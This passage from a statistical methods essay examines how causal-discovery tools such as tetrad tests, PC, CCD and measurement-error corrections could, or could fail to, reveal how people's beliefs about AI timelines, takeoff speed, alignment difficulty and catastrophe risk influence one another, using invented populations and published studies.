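Conditional independence is not the only trace that a hidden cause can leave. Number timelines 1, takeoff speed 2, alignment difficulty 3 and catastrophe probability 4, and let λ₁ to λ₄ be the strength of the disposition's influence on each answer. If the disposition is the only thing that connects the answers, then r12 = λ₁λ₂, r34 = λ₃λ₄, and so on for every pair. The four correlations can be multiplied in pairs in three ways, each using every answer once, and all three products are equal:

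r12 × r34 = r13 × r24 = r14 × r23 = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄.

Statisticians call the differences between these products tetrad differences, and say they vanish when they equal zero. In the invented population with a shared disposition, each product is .5 × .5 = .25, so the differences vanish. In the main invented example, the products are .25, 0 and 0, because two of them include a correlation of zero with alignment difficulty. Given enough respondents, a tetrad test would therefore reject a single disposition as the explanation of the main example.

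Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, trace this idea to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that school grades in classics, French, English and mathematics were strongly correlated. He attributed this to a single factor, general intelligence, and to abilities specific to each subject. Heninger's general factor of doom has the same form, with beliefs in place of grades.

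Equal products are evidence for a hidden factor but do not prove that one exists. A network model can fit the same data as a factor model, because a causal graph with a link between every pair of variables can reproduce any set of correlations. The regression model above reproduces those in the disposition example. But the influences in such a network must have particular sizes to make the products equal, whereas a single disposition makes them equal whatever its strength. Preferring the disposition for this reason is similar to assuming faithfulness, because both treat exact coincidences as unlikely.

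Bottom-line inference makes the products equal too. In the invented population where it operates with a strength of 0.5, each product is .25 × .5 = .125. Catastrophe probability is the common cause there instead of the disposition, and the equation holds whether the common cause is a survey answer or a hidden trait. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2012) handles this by also checking partial correlations. If fixing one answer makes two others uncorrelated, the procedure does not count the tetrads among those answers as evidence of a hidden factor. Similarly, equal products among the four beliefs would point to a disposition if the premises still correlate once catastrophe probability is fixed, and to bottom-line inference or a chain through catastrophe probability if they do not.

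### Curved relationships

The equation assumes that the disposition affects every answer linearly, but it may not affect catastrophe estimates that way. Most of these estimates are near zero in surveys of machine learning researchers. A slightly gloomier outlook might barely change an optimist's estimate but add 20 percentage points to a pessimist's.

Ying and colleagues simulated four variables that shared a single hidden cause, which had curved effects on two of them. With mild curvature, the standard tetrad test wrongly rejected a single cause in 8.5% of samples of 500 and 15.5% of samples of 1,000, instead of the intended 5%. With stronger curvature, those rates rose to 85% and 99.5%. They propose a more general test, and in these simulations its most flexible version made this mistake in at most 0.5% of samples.

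The flexible version is less sensitive, though. When Ying and colleagues added a weak direct influence between two of the variables, with linear effects, the standard test detected the departure from a single cause in 73% of samples of 500 and the flexible one in 45%. Passing either test doesn't prove that there is only one hidden cause, because other structures can sometimes imply the same pattern that the tests check for.

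They also applied the tests to attitudes in the World Values Survey, in which 3,997 Canadians had rated how justifiable it is to claim benefits without being entitled to them, avoid a fare on public transport, cheat on taxes or accept a bribe. After adjusting for gender, age, education and income, none of the tests rejected the hypothesis of one common factor (p-values ranged from .24 to .79). Ying and colleagues interpret the factor as honesty.

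With almost 4,000 respondents, this is reasonable evidence that one factor accounts for most of the correlation among the four ratings. That factor may not be honesty, because people who avoid the extremes of any rating scale might produce a similar pattern. Similarly, a factor behind AI beliefs would not have to be pessimism.

### Algorithms that search for hidden factors

With more than four questions, an algorithm can look for groups of answers that share a hidden cause. *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* (Silva, Scheines and colleagues, 2006) describes procedures that find such groups and then look for causal relations among the hidden causes. One well-known version is BuildPureClusters. A group is "pure" if a single hidden cause influences every answer in it and nothing else connects those answers to each other or to the rest of the survey.

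The version in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* first separates answers that are uncorrelated, then pairs that never satisfy the tetrad equations together with any two other answers. It also uses a test with six answers to find pairs that have different hidden causes. Suppose X satisfies all the tetrad equations with A, B and Y, and also with Y, C and D. If X and Y had the same hidden cause, that cause would account for the correlations among all six answers, and the answers would satisfy every tetrad equation. If any equation fails, for instance because r(XY) × r(AC) differs from r(XA) × r(YC), then X and Y have different causes. The algorithm groups the answers that no test has separated, and discards answers until the groups are pure.

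FindOneFactorClusters, which Kummerfeld and Ramsey published in 2016, finds every set of three answers that satisfies the tetrad equations with any fourth answer in the model, then combines these sets into larger groups. *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) explains that three answers from a pure group satisfy the equations even when the fourth answer has a different hidden cause.

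Heninger's nine questions about AI would suit these algorithms better than the four beliefs do. The answers might reflect two outlooks instead of one, such as a view about how easily AGI will arrive and another about how hard it is to align anything with human interests. However, each outlook would need at least three questions. If only timelines and takeoff speed reflected the first outlook, BuildPureClusters would discard it, because the method drops hidden causes with fewer than three indicators even when they exist, according to Tetrad's manual page *BPC*. The method also needs fairly large samples. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) develops a newer method that compares whole models instead of testing tetrads one at a time, but this part of the paper still assumes that each answer has one hidden cause and that each hidden cause affects at least three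 answers.

### When disposition and reasoning are mixed

Purity is the least realistic of these requirements for AI beliefs. A person can have a gloomy outlook and also reason from one belief to another, and both can connect their answers.

Suppose a disposition makes all four answers correlate at .5, and some additional connection raises the correlation between takeoff speed and catastrophe probability to .65. The products are now .25, .325 and .25, so the test would reject a single disposition if the survey were large enough. With 236 respondents, the difference would be a little over two standard errors. But the test would not show where the extra correlation came from, because at least four explanations fit these correlations exactly. People might infer catastrophe from a fast takeoff, or a fast takeoff from catastrophe. A second hidden trait might affect both answers. Or there might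 be two correlated dispositions, one behind takeoff speed and catastrophe probability and the other behind timelines and alignment difficulty.

The clustering algorithms would not resolve this either. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) describes a method that allows some direct connections between answers, but it recovers a hidden cause only if some set of four answers is connected only through that cause. A survey with one question for each of the four beliefs has only one set of four answers, so a single direct influence between them is enough to break this condition.

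Sometimes a mixture passes the test completely. Take one more invented population, in which a disposition influences the three premises with a strength of .71 but has no direct influence on catastrophe probability. People reason their way to that answer, giving each premise equal weight:

C = 0.25 S + 0.25 F + 0.25 H + other influences.

Timelines then correlate with catastrophe probability at .25 + .25 × .5 + .25 × .5 = .5, and so do the other two premises. All six correlations are .5 and all three products are .25, exactly as if the disposition had influenced every answer directly. If the data are Gaussian, the correlations fully determine how the answers are related, so no test can distinguish the two populations. Ni describes the same problem in a smaller example, where different combinations of strengths for a hidden cause and a direct influence can produce the same data.

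Unequal weights would make the products differ, but not necessarily by much. For example, weights of 0.1 for timelines, 0.25 for takeoff speed and 0.4 for alignment difficulty would give products of about 0.29, 0.25 and 0.21, and a survey of 236 people could easily be too small to detect the difference.

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on which explanation is correct. Suppose an intervention made everyone expect AGI one standard deviation sooner. If the disposition influences all four answers directly, catastrophe estimates would not change. If it influences only the premises and people reason from them, the estimates would rise by 0.25 standard deviations. If there is no disposition and each belief influences those after it in the order the analyst chose earlier, the estimates would rise by 0.5 standard deviations.

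## What if beliefs influence each other in both directions, or differently in different people?

In the invented populations so far, everyone reasoned in the same way, and no two beliefs influenced each other in both directions. Real respondents may not fit either assumption. For example, AI forecasters disagree about whether short timelines should go with a fast takeoff or a slow one.

### The disagreement over timelines and takeoff speed

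Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. One argument is that a slow takeoff is a reason to expect shorter timelines to AGI, because AI systems that fall short of AGI would already be very useful. They would speed up AI research and attract money and people to the field.

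In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected to the claim that slow takeoff means a larger impact from AI, sooner. The impact comes sooner relative to when superintelligence becomes reachable, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually place that date later. They also expect the big effects to come later, counting from today.

Kokotajlo accepts Christiano's mechanism but thinks a different one outweighs it. He argues that the less computing power AGI takes to train, the sooner it will arrive and the faster AI will go on to reach superhuman ability. The two arguments are compatible. Among people who agree on how hard AGI is to build, those who expect a slow takeoff might have shorter timelines, even if people who expect a slow takeoff have longer timelines overall.

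Kokotajlo has since become less sure. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model that he helped to build, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoff. AI progress accelerates at least as sharply as in the group's previous model in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach superhuman coding ability in 2027. The team built in part of this relationship by assuming that some parameters correlate. Kokotajlo writes of the result, "I'm not sure that's correct", because a later AGI would arrive in a world with far more computing power, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

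### When half the sample reasons each way

Suppose that in half of the main invented population, expecting AGI sooner raises the expected takeoff speed by 0.5, as before, and in the other half it lowers it by 0.5. The correlation between timelines (S) and takeoff speed (F) is .5 in one half and −.5 in the other, so it is zero in the pooled survey. The pooled correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability (C) is also zero. PC therefore deletes every link to timelines and returns F → C ← H, where H is alignment difficulty.

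PC deleted the link between expected AGI timing and catastrophe estimates, which is right on average. If an intervention made everyone expect AGI one standard deviation sooner, the mean catastrophe estimate would stay the same. But the link exists in every member of the population, so half of the estimates would rise by 0.2 standard deviations and the other half would fall by 0.2.

The two groups don't have to be the same size for their correlations to largely cancel out. If the correlation is 0.5 among a share p of respondents and −0.5 among the rest, the pooled correlation is 0.5 × (2p − 1). With 236 respondents, the test would probably miss the link for any split between 37:63 and 63:37.

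The two answers are not independent, even though their correlation is zero. People with unusually early or late timelines also tend to have unusual views on takeoff, in one direction or the other, and the squares of the two scores correlate at .25. A partial correlation cannot detect this, but a more general test of independence might. Machine learning researchers may have held two opposing views of how timelines and takeoff speed are connected, which could also explain the lack of correlation in Heninger's quick check.

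People can also agree on the sign of the link between two beliefs but disagree about the direction of inference. Christiano's kind of slow takeoff is hard to reconcile with AGI in under ten years, because if both were true, the world economy should already be speeding up. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, responded mostly by doubting the short timelines, while Kokotajlo mostly doubted the slow takeoff. The arrow therefore runs from takeoff speed to timelines for Christiano and Cotra, and the opposite way for Kokotajlo.

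A mixture like this can mislead PC about the direction in which people reason, which is the question that matters most here. Suppose half of another invented population infers catastrophe probability from two unrelated premises, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.5. The other half starts from catastrophe probability and infers the premises with the same strengths. The premises correlate at 0 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, so they correlate at 0.1 in the pooled survey. With perfect tests, PC would keep all three links and draw no arrows. With 236 respondents, it would miss the correlation of 0.1 about two times in three, and would then usually draw arrows from both premises to catastrophe probability (F → C ← H). The analyst would conclude that people reason from premises to catastrophe, although only half of them do.

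*Causal Discovery with a Mixture of DAGs* (2019) notes that most methods that allow loops assume the distribution is stable across time and populations. Two earlier methods for recovering several graphs at once required each group's answers to follow a distribution of a known form.

### Influences that cancel within one person

One person may also accept arguments that pull in opposite directions. Return to the main invented example and suppose that people also think an early AGI would resemble today's systems and be safer for that reason. Timelines then lower catastrophe estimates directly by 0.2, while still raising them by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through takeoff speed:

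C = 0.4 F + 0.5 H − 0.2 S + other influences
= 0.4 × (0.5 S + other influences on F) + 0.5 H − 0.2 S + other influences.

The terms in S add up to zero, so timelines and catastrophe probability are independent. Averin and colleagues use the same structure to illustrate a violation of faithfulness.

PC deletes the link between timelines and catastrophe probability in its first round and records an empty separating set. It then draws both S → F ← C and F → C ← H, which orient the link between takeoff speed and catastrophe probability in opposite directions. A missed test in a small sample produced the same conflict earlier, but here every test result is correct, so surveying more people would not help. The conservative version of PC makes the same mistake, because takeoff speed is in none of the sets that separate timelines from catastrophe probability. Testing that pair with takeoff speed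 held fixed would expose the problem, since their partial correlation is then −.18. PC never runs this test because it has already deleted their link.

In a real survey, the test can miss a direct effect even when the two effects only come close to cancelling. With 236 respondents, any direct effect between about −0.07 and −0.33 would leave a correlation that the test would probably miss. If every direct effect from −1 to 1 were equally likely, 13% of them would fall in that range.

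Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied how often such near misses occur. They used a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, which requires every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero to be larger than some cut-off. They generated thousands of random graphs with strengths drawn evenly between −1 and 1. Nearly all the sparse graphs with ten variables violated the condition at a cut-off of .1, about 90% at .01 and about 70% at .001.

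With four beliefs, there are far fewer chances for this to happen, because there are only 24 correlations and partial correlations to check, compared with 11,520 for ten variables. Even so, the formula that Uhler and colleagues derive for the simplest graphs implies that at least 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of four-belief chains would fail at a cut-off of .1. A chain has only one route between any two beliefs, so it fails only if some link is weak. Graphs with several routes can fail even if every influence is strong, and they are more realistic for AI beliefs, since someone can find an argument connecting almost any pair. These figures also depend on how strong the influences tend to be, and if most are weak, failures are more common.

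Near-cancellation also limits what a large sample can guarantee. For any one faithful population, the chance that PC returns the wrong equivalence class shrinks towards zero as the survey grows. But Uhler and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by James Robins and others that this convergence is not uniform. For any sample size, there are faithful populations in which influences cancel so nearly that PC would still often return the wrong class. So however large the survey, an analyst can't claim that, say, "the chance of a wrong graph is at most 5%" without also assuming that no influence is too weak and no near-cancellation too close.

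The problem is not knowing the order of the beliefs. An analyst who knew that timelines came first and catastrophe probability last could regress catastrophe probability on the other three answers and recover the direct effect of −0.2.

### Answers linked by definition or arithmetic

Two answers can also correlate because respondents define a term differently. For example, every respondent in 2026 might expect the same future, in which AI can do most office work in 2028, matches the best scientists in 2038 and becomes superintelligent in 2040. Some of them call the 2028 system AGI, so they report a timeline of two years and a takeoff of twelve years. The others reserve the term for the 2038 system, so they report a timeline of twelve years and a takeoff of two years. Short timelines then correlate perfectly with slow takeoff, even though the respondents disagree only about what "AGI" means.

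Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. AI Impacts reduces this problem by defining HLMI for all respondents and asking about fixed periods after it arrives, though respondents may still differ on what counts as doing "every task" better than humans.

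Arithmetic can also link beliefs. Some people estimate the probability of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several stages, such as the chance that an advanced AI is misaligned and the chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. The logarithm of their answer is then the sum of the logarithms of the stage probabilities. This is real reasoning, because changing the probability of one stage would change the product. But the stages explain almost all the variation in the final answer, and PC requires some variation that they don't explain.

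Suppose a survey asks for two unrelated stage probabilities, the catastrophe probability found by multiplying them, and support for pausing AI development. Support for a pause depends only on catastrophe probability, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. PC first deletes the links between the stages and support for a pause, because those answers are independent once catastrophe probability is fixed. It then tests the link between catastrophe probability and support for a pause with both stages fixed. Everyone with the same two stage probabilities has the same catastrophe probability, so it cannot correlate with support among them, and PC deletes that link too. Support for a pause ends up with no links, despite the 0.6 correlation.

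Formally, the partial correlation in that last test is zero divided by zero, so some software would report an error. A nearly exact relationship is harder to notice. If other influences made up 2% of the variance in catastrophe probability, the partial correlation would be .11, and a test on a survey of 236 people would fail to detect it almost two times in three.

### Feedback between premises and conclusions

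Holyoak and Simon's mock jurors adjusted their view of the arguments to fit their verdict, and presumably the arguments had also helped them to reach it. AI beliefs may work the same way. Suppose the main invented example also had an influence running back from catastrophe probability to takeoff speed:

F = 0.5 S + 0.3 C + other influences,
C = 0.4 F + 0.5 H + other influences.

When a person revises one of these two beliefs, the other changes, which changes the first again. Each trip around the loop multiplies the change by 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the beliefs soon settle. Suppose the survey takes place after they have settled.

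Timelines and alignment difficulty remain uncorrelated, so PC deletes their link. It keeps the other five links because those pairs stay dependent whichever answers it conditions on. The output has four arrows, S → F ← H and S → C ← H, plus an undirected link between F and C. Two of the arrows, S → C and H → F, are false, because no one in this population infers catastrophe directly from timelines or a fast takeoff from hard alignment. If the analyst assumed that takeoff speed came before catastrophe probability and estimated the strengths by regression, takeoff speed would appear to have a direct effect of 0.62 on catastrophe estimates instead of 0.4, and short timelines would appear to lower those estimates directly by 0.12.

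*An integrated multimodal model of alcohol use disorder* applied a loop-free method to data from a single time point. It warns of a different error, where the output may show a two-way connection as an arrow in only its predominant direction. In the invented example, the loop also creates arrows between beliefs inside it and beliefs outside it.

The data do contain a sign of the loop. Timelines and alignment difficulty are independent when nothing is held fixed, and also when takeoff speed and catastrophe probability are both held fixed. In PC's graph, takeoff speed and catastrophe probability are colliders between timelines and alignment difficulty, so holding them fixed should create a dependence. No loop-free graph that keeps the five links predicts both independencies, even with hidden common causes. PC doesn't detect the second independence because it never retests a pair after deleting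 the link between them.

Thomas Richardson designed the Cyclic Causal Discovery algorithm (CCD), published in 1996 in *A Discovery Algorithm for Directed Cyclic Graphs*, to use patterns like this one. In the invented example, the independencies imply that takeoff speed and catastrophe probability influence each other. They leave two possible graphs: the true one, and one in which timelines influence catastrophe probability directly while alignment difficulty influences takeoff speed. The second graph could reproduce the same correlations only if each trip around its loop multiplied every change by about 8.3. Beliefs would then never settle, which is a good reason to reject that graph.

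Methods that tolerate loops differ in what they assume:

| Method | Hidden common causes | Kind of loop |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Not allowed | None |
| CCD | Not allowed | Linear influences |
| CCI (Cyclic Causal Inference) | Allowed | Linear influences or discrete variables |
| FCI | Allowed | Curved influences, under suitable versions of the Markov and faithfulness conditions |

Strobl (2018), in *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles, Latent Variables*, introduced CCI to extend CCD to hidden causes and selection bias. FCI was designed for graphs without loops, but Mooij and Claassen (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, proved that the unmodified algorithm's output is also correct for a broad class of systems with loops. However, the analyst has to interpret the marks differently, because a link that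 FCI leaves undirected may now stand for a loop.

For AI beliefs, CCD has the same drawback as PC: it assumes in advance that there is no shared disposition. *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) states that CCD's output is incomplete, so it can leave open some questions that the independencies would answer. The second independency in the invented example also requires linear influences, and would generally disappear if they were curved. Psychologists have only begun to try these methods. In *Follow-up Study*, Park (2023) describes simulations that compare CCD with partial correlation networks, and explains that CCD too returns a class of equivalent graphs.

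### Differences between people and changes within a person

A correlation between people can have the opposite sign from the relationship within each of them. Suppose each answer is the sum of a person's usual view and a temporary departure from it, perhaps after a week of AI news, and that usual views account for 80% of the variance in both timelines and catastrophe probability. The correlation in the survey is then

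0.8 × (correlation between usual views) + 0.2 × (correlation between departures).

Suppose people's usual views account for 80% of the variance in both how soon they expect AGI and how likely they think catastrophe is, and departures from those views account for the other 20%. If the usual views correlate at .5 and the departures at −.5, a one-time survey shows a correlation of (.8 × .5) + (.2 × −.5) = .3. People with shorter timelines tend to give higher catastrophe estimates, even though a person's estimate tends to fall when they come to expect AGI sooner than they usually do.

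Differences between people match changes within a person only under a strong condition called ergodicity, which roughly requires that everyone follow the same process and that the process not change over time. *Equilibrium Causal Models* (Ryan and Dablander, 2025) sets out conditions under which researchers can still learn about within-person processes from one-time data. It treats survey answers as the equilibrium of a process that unfolds over time, which is more plausible for a forecaster who has thought about AI for ten years than for somebody who read their first essay on it last month.

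Following the same people over time would not settle the matter by itself. Between its April and December 2025 models, AI Futures Project pushed back its median forecast of superhuman coding by about three to five years and predicted a slower takeoff. Timelines and takeoff speed moved together, as Kokotajlo's original argument would suggest, but neither change caused the other. Their common cause was the team's decision to rebuild its model. The timelines lengthened mainly because, in the new model, AI speeds up its own development less before it fully automates coding. The predicted takeoff slowed mainly because the team adopted a new way to estimate whether each improvement would come faster than the last.

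### Can anyone change just one belief?

Eronen objected that attempts to change one psychological variable usually change several. A causal claim can be meaningful even if the intervention is only hypothetical, but beliefs are a harder case than most because they serve as evidence for each other. If a trusted forecaster tells someone that AGI is five years away and gives no reasons, that person may conclude that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A consistent reasoner would revise their view of takeoff speed after news about timelines, and vice versa, so the direction of influence would depend on which news arrived first. An arrow between the two beliefs would then describe how people formed their views, but might not predict how new information would change them.

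People are less consistent than that, so the objection is weaker in practice. In Coppock and Green's experiments, changing one political attitude often left related attitudes unchanged, which suggests that some messages affect fewer beliefs than Eronen feared. Beliefs about AI may be more tightly connected than political attitudes, so messages that change only one belief could be harder to find.

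Researchers can also learn from messages that change several beliefs, provided they measure all the changes. Suppose one message makes people expect AGI sooner by 0.4 standard deviations and takeoff to be faster by 0.3, and raises catastrophe estimates by 0.12. A second message changes the same three answers by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.20. If x and y are the direct effects of timelines and takeoff speed on catastrophe estimates, then

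0.4x + 0.3y = 0.12,
0.1x + 0.5y = 0.20,

and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 0.4, as in the main invented example. Neither message changed only one belief, but together they separate the two effects. The calculation requires that the messages affect catastrophe estimates only through these two beliefs, which a frightening message would not, and that the effects be the same for everyone who reads them.

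## How do noisy and rounded answers distort the tests?

Every test described so far uses survey answers to evaluate causal claims about beliefs, but an answer can differ from the belief behind it. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 7% chance may type 5% one day and 10% another, or may misread the question. The reliability of a question's answers is the share of their variance across respondents that comes from differences in belief rather than from this kind of noise.

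Noise differs from the "other influences" in the invented examples. If a documentary raises someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, that change may affect their other beliefs, but a mistake in filling out the form affects only the recorded answer. Blom and colleagues make this distinction in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018). Because answers contain noise, people who give the same answer can still differ in the belief, so holding the answer fixed only partly controls for the belief.

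### Controlling for a noisy answer

In another invented population, people start from their probability of catastrophe, which influences their belief in each of the three premises with a strength of .7. Any two premises then correlate at .7 × .7 = .49 and are independent once catastrophe probability is fixed.

Now suppose the survey measures the premises perfectly but the catastrophe answer has a reliability of .7. The correlation between each premise and that answer falls from .7 to .7 × √.7 ≈ .59, and the partial correlation between two premises becomes

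(.49 − .59²) / (1 − .59²) ≈ .22.

In *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017) derive a general formula for this case. If R is the reliability of the control and ρ is the strength of both links, the formula simplifies to ρ²(1 − R) / (1 − Rρ²).

| Reliability of the catastrophe answer (invented data) | Partial correlation between two premises | Respondents needed to detect it 80% of the time |
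|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None to detect |
| .9 | .09 | 1,020 |
| .7 | .22 | 156 |
| .4 | .37 | 58 |

The reliability of .4 in the last row is fairly typical for a single question in psychology, according to *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016). If a six-question scale has the conventionally acceptable reliability of .8, each question has a reliability of about .4.

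Noise in the premises weakens the false signal. If all the answers had a reliability of .7, the partial correlation would be .14, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 430 people.

These respondents would appear to have a shared disposition. Their true catastrophe belief is now an unmeasured common cause of all four answers, and a disposition that influenced the premises with a strength of .7 and the catastrophe answer with a strength of .84 would produce exactly the same correlations. Under either explanation, the tetrad equations hold and the premises still correlate after conditioning on the noisy catastrophe answer. FCI would leave a circle at both ends of every link.

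In the main invented example, a reliability of .7 for the answer on takeoff speed would raise the partial correlation between timelines and catastrophe probability from zero to .07. Given enough respondents, PC would keep that link and draw an arrow from timelines to catastrophe probability, although timelines have no direct influence there. PC would still draw the arrow from alignment difficulty to catastrophe probability, because independent noise cannot make unrelated beliefs correlate.

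### Why a larger survey can make things worse

Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate the problem using ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two had a correlation of .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it (−.02), but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of .4, only reduced it to .33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the link remained after controlling for the ratings in 92% of runs.

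More data do not help, because the leftover correlation exists in the answers of the whole population, and a larger sample only measures it more precisely. In the main invented example, a test at the 5% level would find the false link between timelines and catastrophe probability in about 19% of surveys of 236 people and about 96% of surveys of 2,778 people, the size of AI Impacts' 2023 sample. Westfall and Yarkoni also find that false alarms are usually most common when reliability is moderate, between about .3 and .7. Very noisy answers barely correlate with anything, so there is little left to detect.

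In small samples, noise can also hide real correlations. Suppose people reason from the bottom line with a strength of .5, as in an earlier invented population, and every answer has a reliability of .4. The correlation between two premises falls from .25 to .10. With 236 respondents, a test would miss this correlation about two times in three, and PC would then usually draw arrows from both premises to catastrophe probability. With 2,778 respondents, a test would almost always detect the correlation, and it would usually remain after holding the catastrophe answer fixed. The smaller survey would therefore tend to wrongly suggest that people reason from premises, and the larger one that a shared disposition shapes their answers.

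Switching to an algorithm that scores whole graphs does not avoid the problem. Scheines and Ramsey found in 2016 that even minor noise considerably reduced the accuracy of a fast version of GES, one such algorithm.

### The best-measured belief can look central

Noise can also change which belief appears to connect the others. Suppose takeoff speed influences alignment difficulty, which influences catastrophe probability. With perfect answers, alignment difficulty correlates at .7 with each of the other two beliefs, which correlate at .49 with each other. If only the alignment answer is noisy, with a reliability of .4, its two correlations fall to .44, and the strongest correlation is now between takeoff speed and catastrophe probability.

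Blom and colleagues describe the same mistake in an example where exercise burns calories and burning calories leads to weight loss. If the calorie measurements are noisy enough, they may look independent of exercise once weight loss is held fixed, and a researcher might conclude that losing weight burns calories.

Geneticists face this problem when they ask whether a gene variant affects a trait through the amount of a particular protein. *The trouble with triples* (Gastonguay, Keele and Churchill, 2023) simulated noisy data from three possible structures, each with a different variable in the middle. The average reliability works out to about .66. Software that had to choose among the three structures was right 62% of the time with samples of 200, and never more than 65% of the time with samples of up to 5,000. It always chose the structure with no direct link between the two variables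 whose estimated correlation was weakest. When the software could also conclude that all three variables were directly linked, which was never true, it did so about 38% of the time with samples of 200 and up to 88% of the time with samples of 5,000.

AI surveys are vulnerable to this because their questions vary widely in quality. If the question about catastrophe is precise and the one about alignment is vague, catastrophe probability could look like the belief that connects the rest, which is the pattern bottom-line inference predicts.

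### Correcting for noise

One remedy is to ask about each belief more than once. AI Impacts' 2023 survey did this for catastrophe, since nearly everyone answered both the question about "extremely bad" outcomes and one of the extinction questions. If the two answers measured the same belief equally well and their noise was independent, the correlation between them would equal the reliability of each.

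Averaging two answers about the same belief reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. If each answer has a reliability of .7, their average has a reliability of .82, which lowers the partial correlation in the first example from .22 to .15. A structural equation model goes further by treating each belief as an unmeasured variable that influences both answers about it, and estimating the correlations among the beliefs themselves.

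Westfall and Yarkoni compared this approach with ordinary regression in data on 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires measured traits such as extraversion, so one questionnaire's score for a trait should have added little to the other's in predicting people's behaviour. The two scores often appeared to make separate contributions in the regressions, but almost never did in the structural equation models.

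The models assume that the questions measure the same belief, but AI Impacts' pair does so only roughly, because the "extremely bad" question takes human-level AI as given and the extinction questions do not. The models also assume that the noise is independent, but shared response habits, such as favouring the ends of every scale, act as another unmeasured common cause of the answers.

Correcting for noise also requires more respondents. In simulations where the control was closely related to both other variables, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 200 people to detect a partial correlation of .2 with 80% power when the control was perfectly reliable. They needed 400 when its reliability was .8 and 2,300 when it was .4.

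With only one question per belief, an analyst can assume a reliability and divide each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the amount of noise is known, PC can run on the corrected figures. But the result is sensitive to the assumption. In the first example, where the true reliability is .7:

- Assuming .8 leaves a partial correlation of .11 between two premises, which suggests a shared disposition.
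- Assuming .7 gives the correct value of zero.
- Assuming .6 gives −.19, and a negative value is what a collider tends to produce.

Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend repeating the analysis with a range of plausible reliabilities to see which conclusions change. For AI beliefs, a conclusion that holds only if reliability is between .68 and .72 would be worth very little.

Other methods try to learn about the noise from the survey itself. Blom and colleagues derive an upper bound on the noise variance from the covariances among the answers and use it to correct the tests. Zhang and colleagues show that the equivalence class can be recovered without knowing the amount of noise if, among other conditions, the noise has the same variance in every answer and enough of the variables influence none of the others. With four variables, at least three must influence none of the others. This is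 true of the three premises in bottom-line inference, but the main invented example doesn't meet the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a graph that fails it may still be recoverable.

Assuming equal noise makes little sense for answers in years, percentages and five-point ratings, though it may be reasonable for readings from a single brain scanner. The method also assumes that the true beliefs have no unmeasured common cause, so it cannot test for a shared disposition. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose an independence test that allows for noise, but it requires linear relationships, Gaussian noise and non-Gaussian beliefs.

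### Five-point scales

Rounding can cause some of the same distortion even if everyone knows exactly what they believe. AI Impacts' alignment question offers only five answers, from "much easier" to "much harder". Suppose a belief is normally distributed and the survey records it in five equally common categories, scored 1 to 5. The score then has a correlation of about .94 with the belief. Controlling for the score is like controlling for an answer with a reliability of .89, and in the first invented population it would leave a partial correlation of about .10 between two premises.

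A polychoric correlation is designed for this situation. It assumes that two underlying variables are jointly normal and that people choose an answer according to which range their value falls in. The software estimates the cut-off points between ranges from how many people choose each answer, then finds the correlation that best fits how often each pair of answers occurs together. An analyst can compute partial correlations from the results, but polychoric estimates are less precise than correlations between exact values, so Fisher's z test overstates the evidence if it uses the full number of respondents.

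A contingency-table test does not assume normality. It groups respondents by their answer to one question and checks whether their answers to two others are related within each group. But three five-point questions have 125 combinations of answers, so a survey of 236 people would average fewer than two people per combination. Holding a fourth five-point question fixed raises the number of combinations to 625. The test also controls only for the answer category, so differences in belief among people who chose the same answer can still make their other answers related.

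AI Impacts' questions are harder to handle because they mix formats. Timeline answers are years or probabilities, the question about the intelligence explosion argument offers five ranges of likelihood, and the extinction questions ask for a percentage. Averin and colleagues call it an open challenge to test such mixed data without first cutting the continuous answers into categories. Copula PC, one attempt at this, assumes that jointly normal variables underlie the answers. It estimates the correlations among these variables using only the order of the answers to each question, then runs PC on those correlations with a sample size reduced to reflect the lost information. Neither copula PC nor polychoric correlation removes ordinary noise, because a misread question produces a wrong answer in any format.

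### Percentages near zero

Catastrophe estimates cluster at round numbers and near zero. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate for the "extremely bad" outcome was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 9%. Ordinary correlations depend heavily on that minority's answers.

The usual alternative is log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

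| Change in the estimate | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| From 1% to 10% | 9 | 2.4 |
| From 10% to 50% | 40 | 2.2 |

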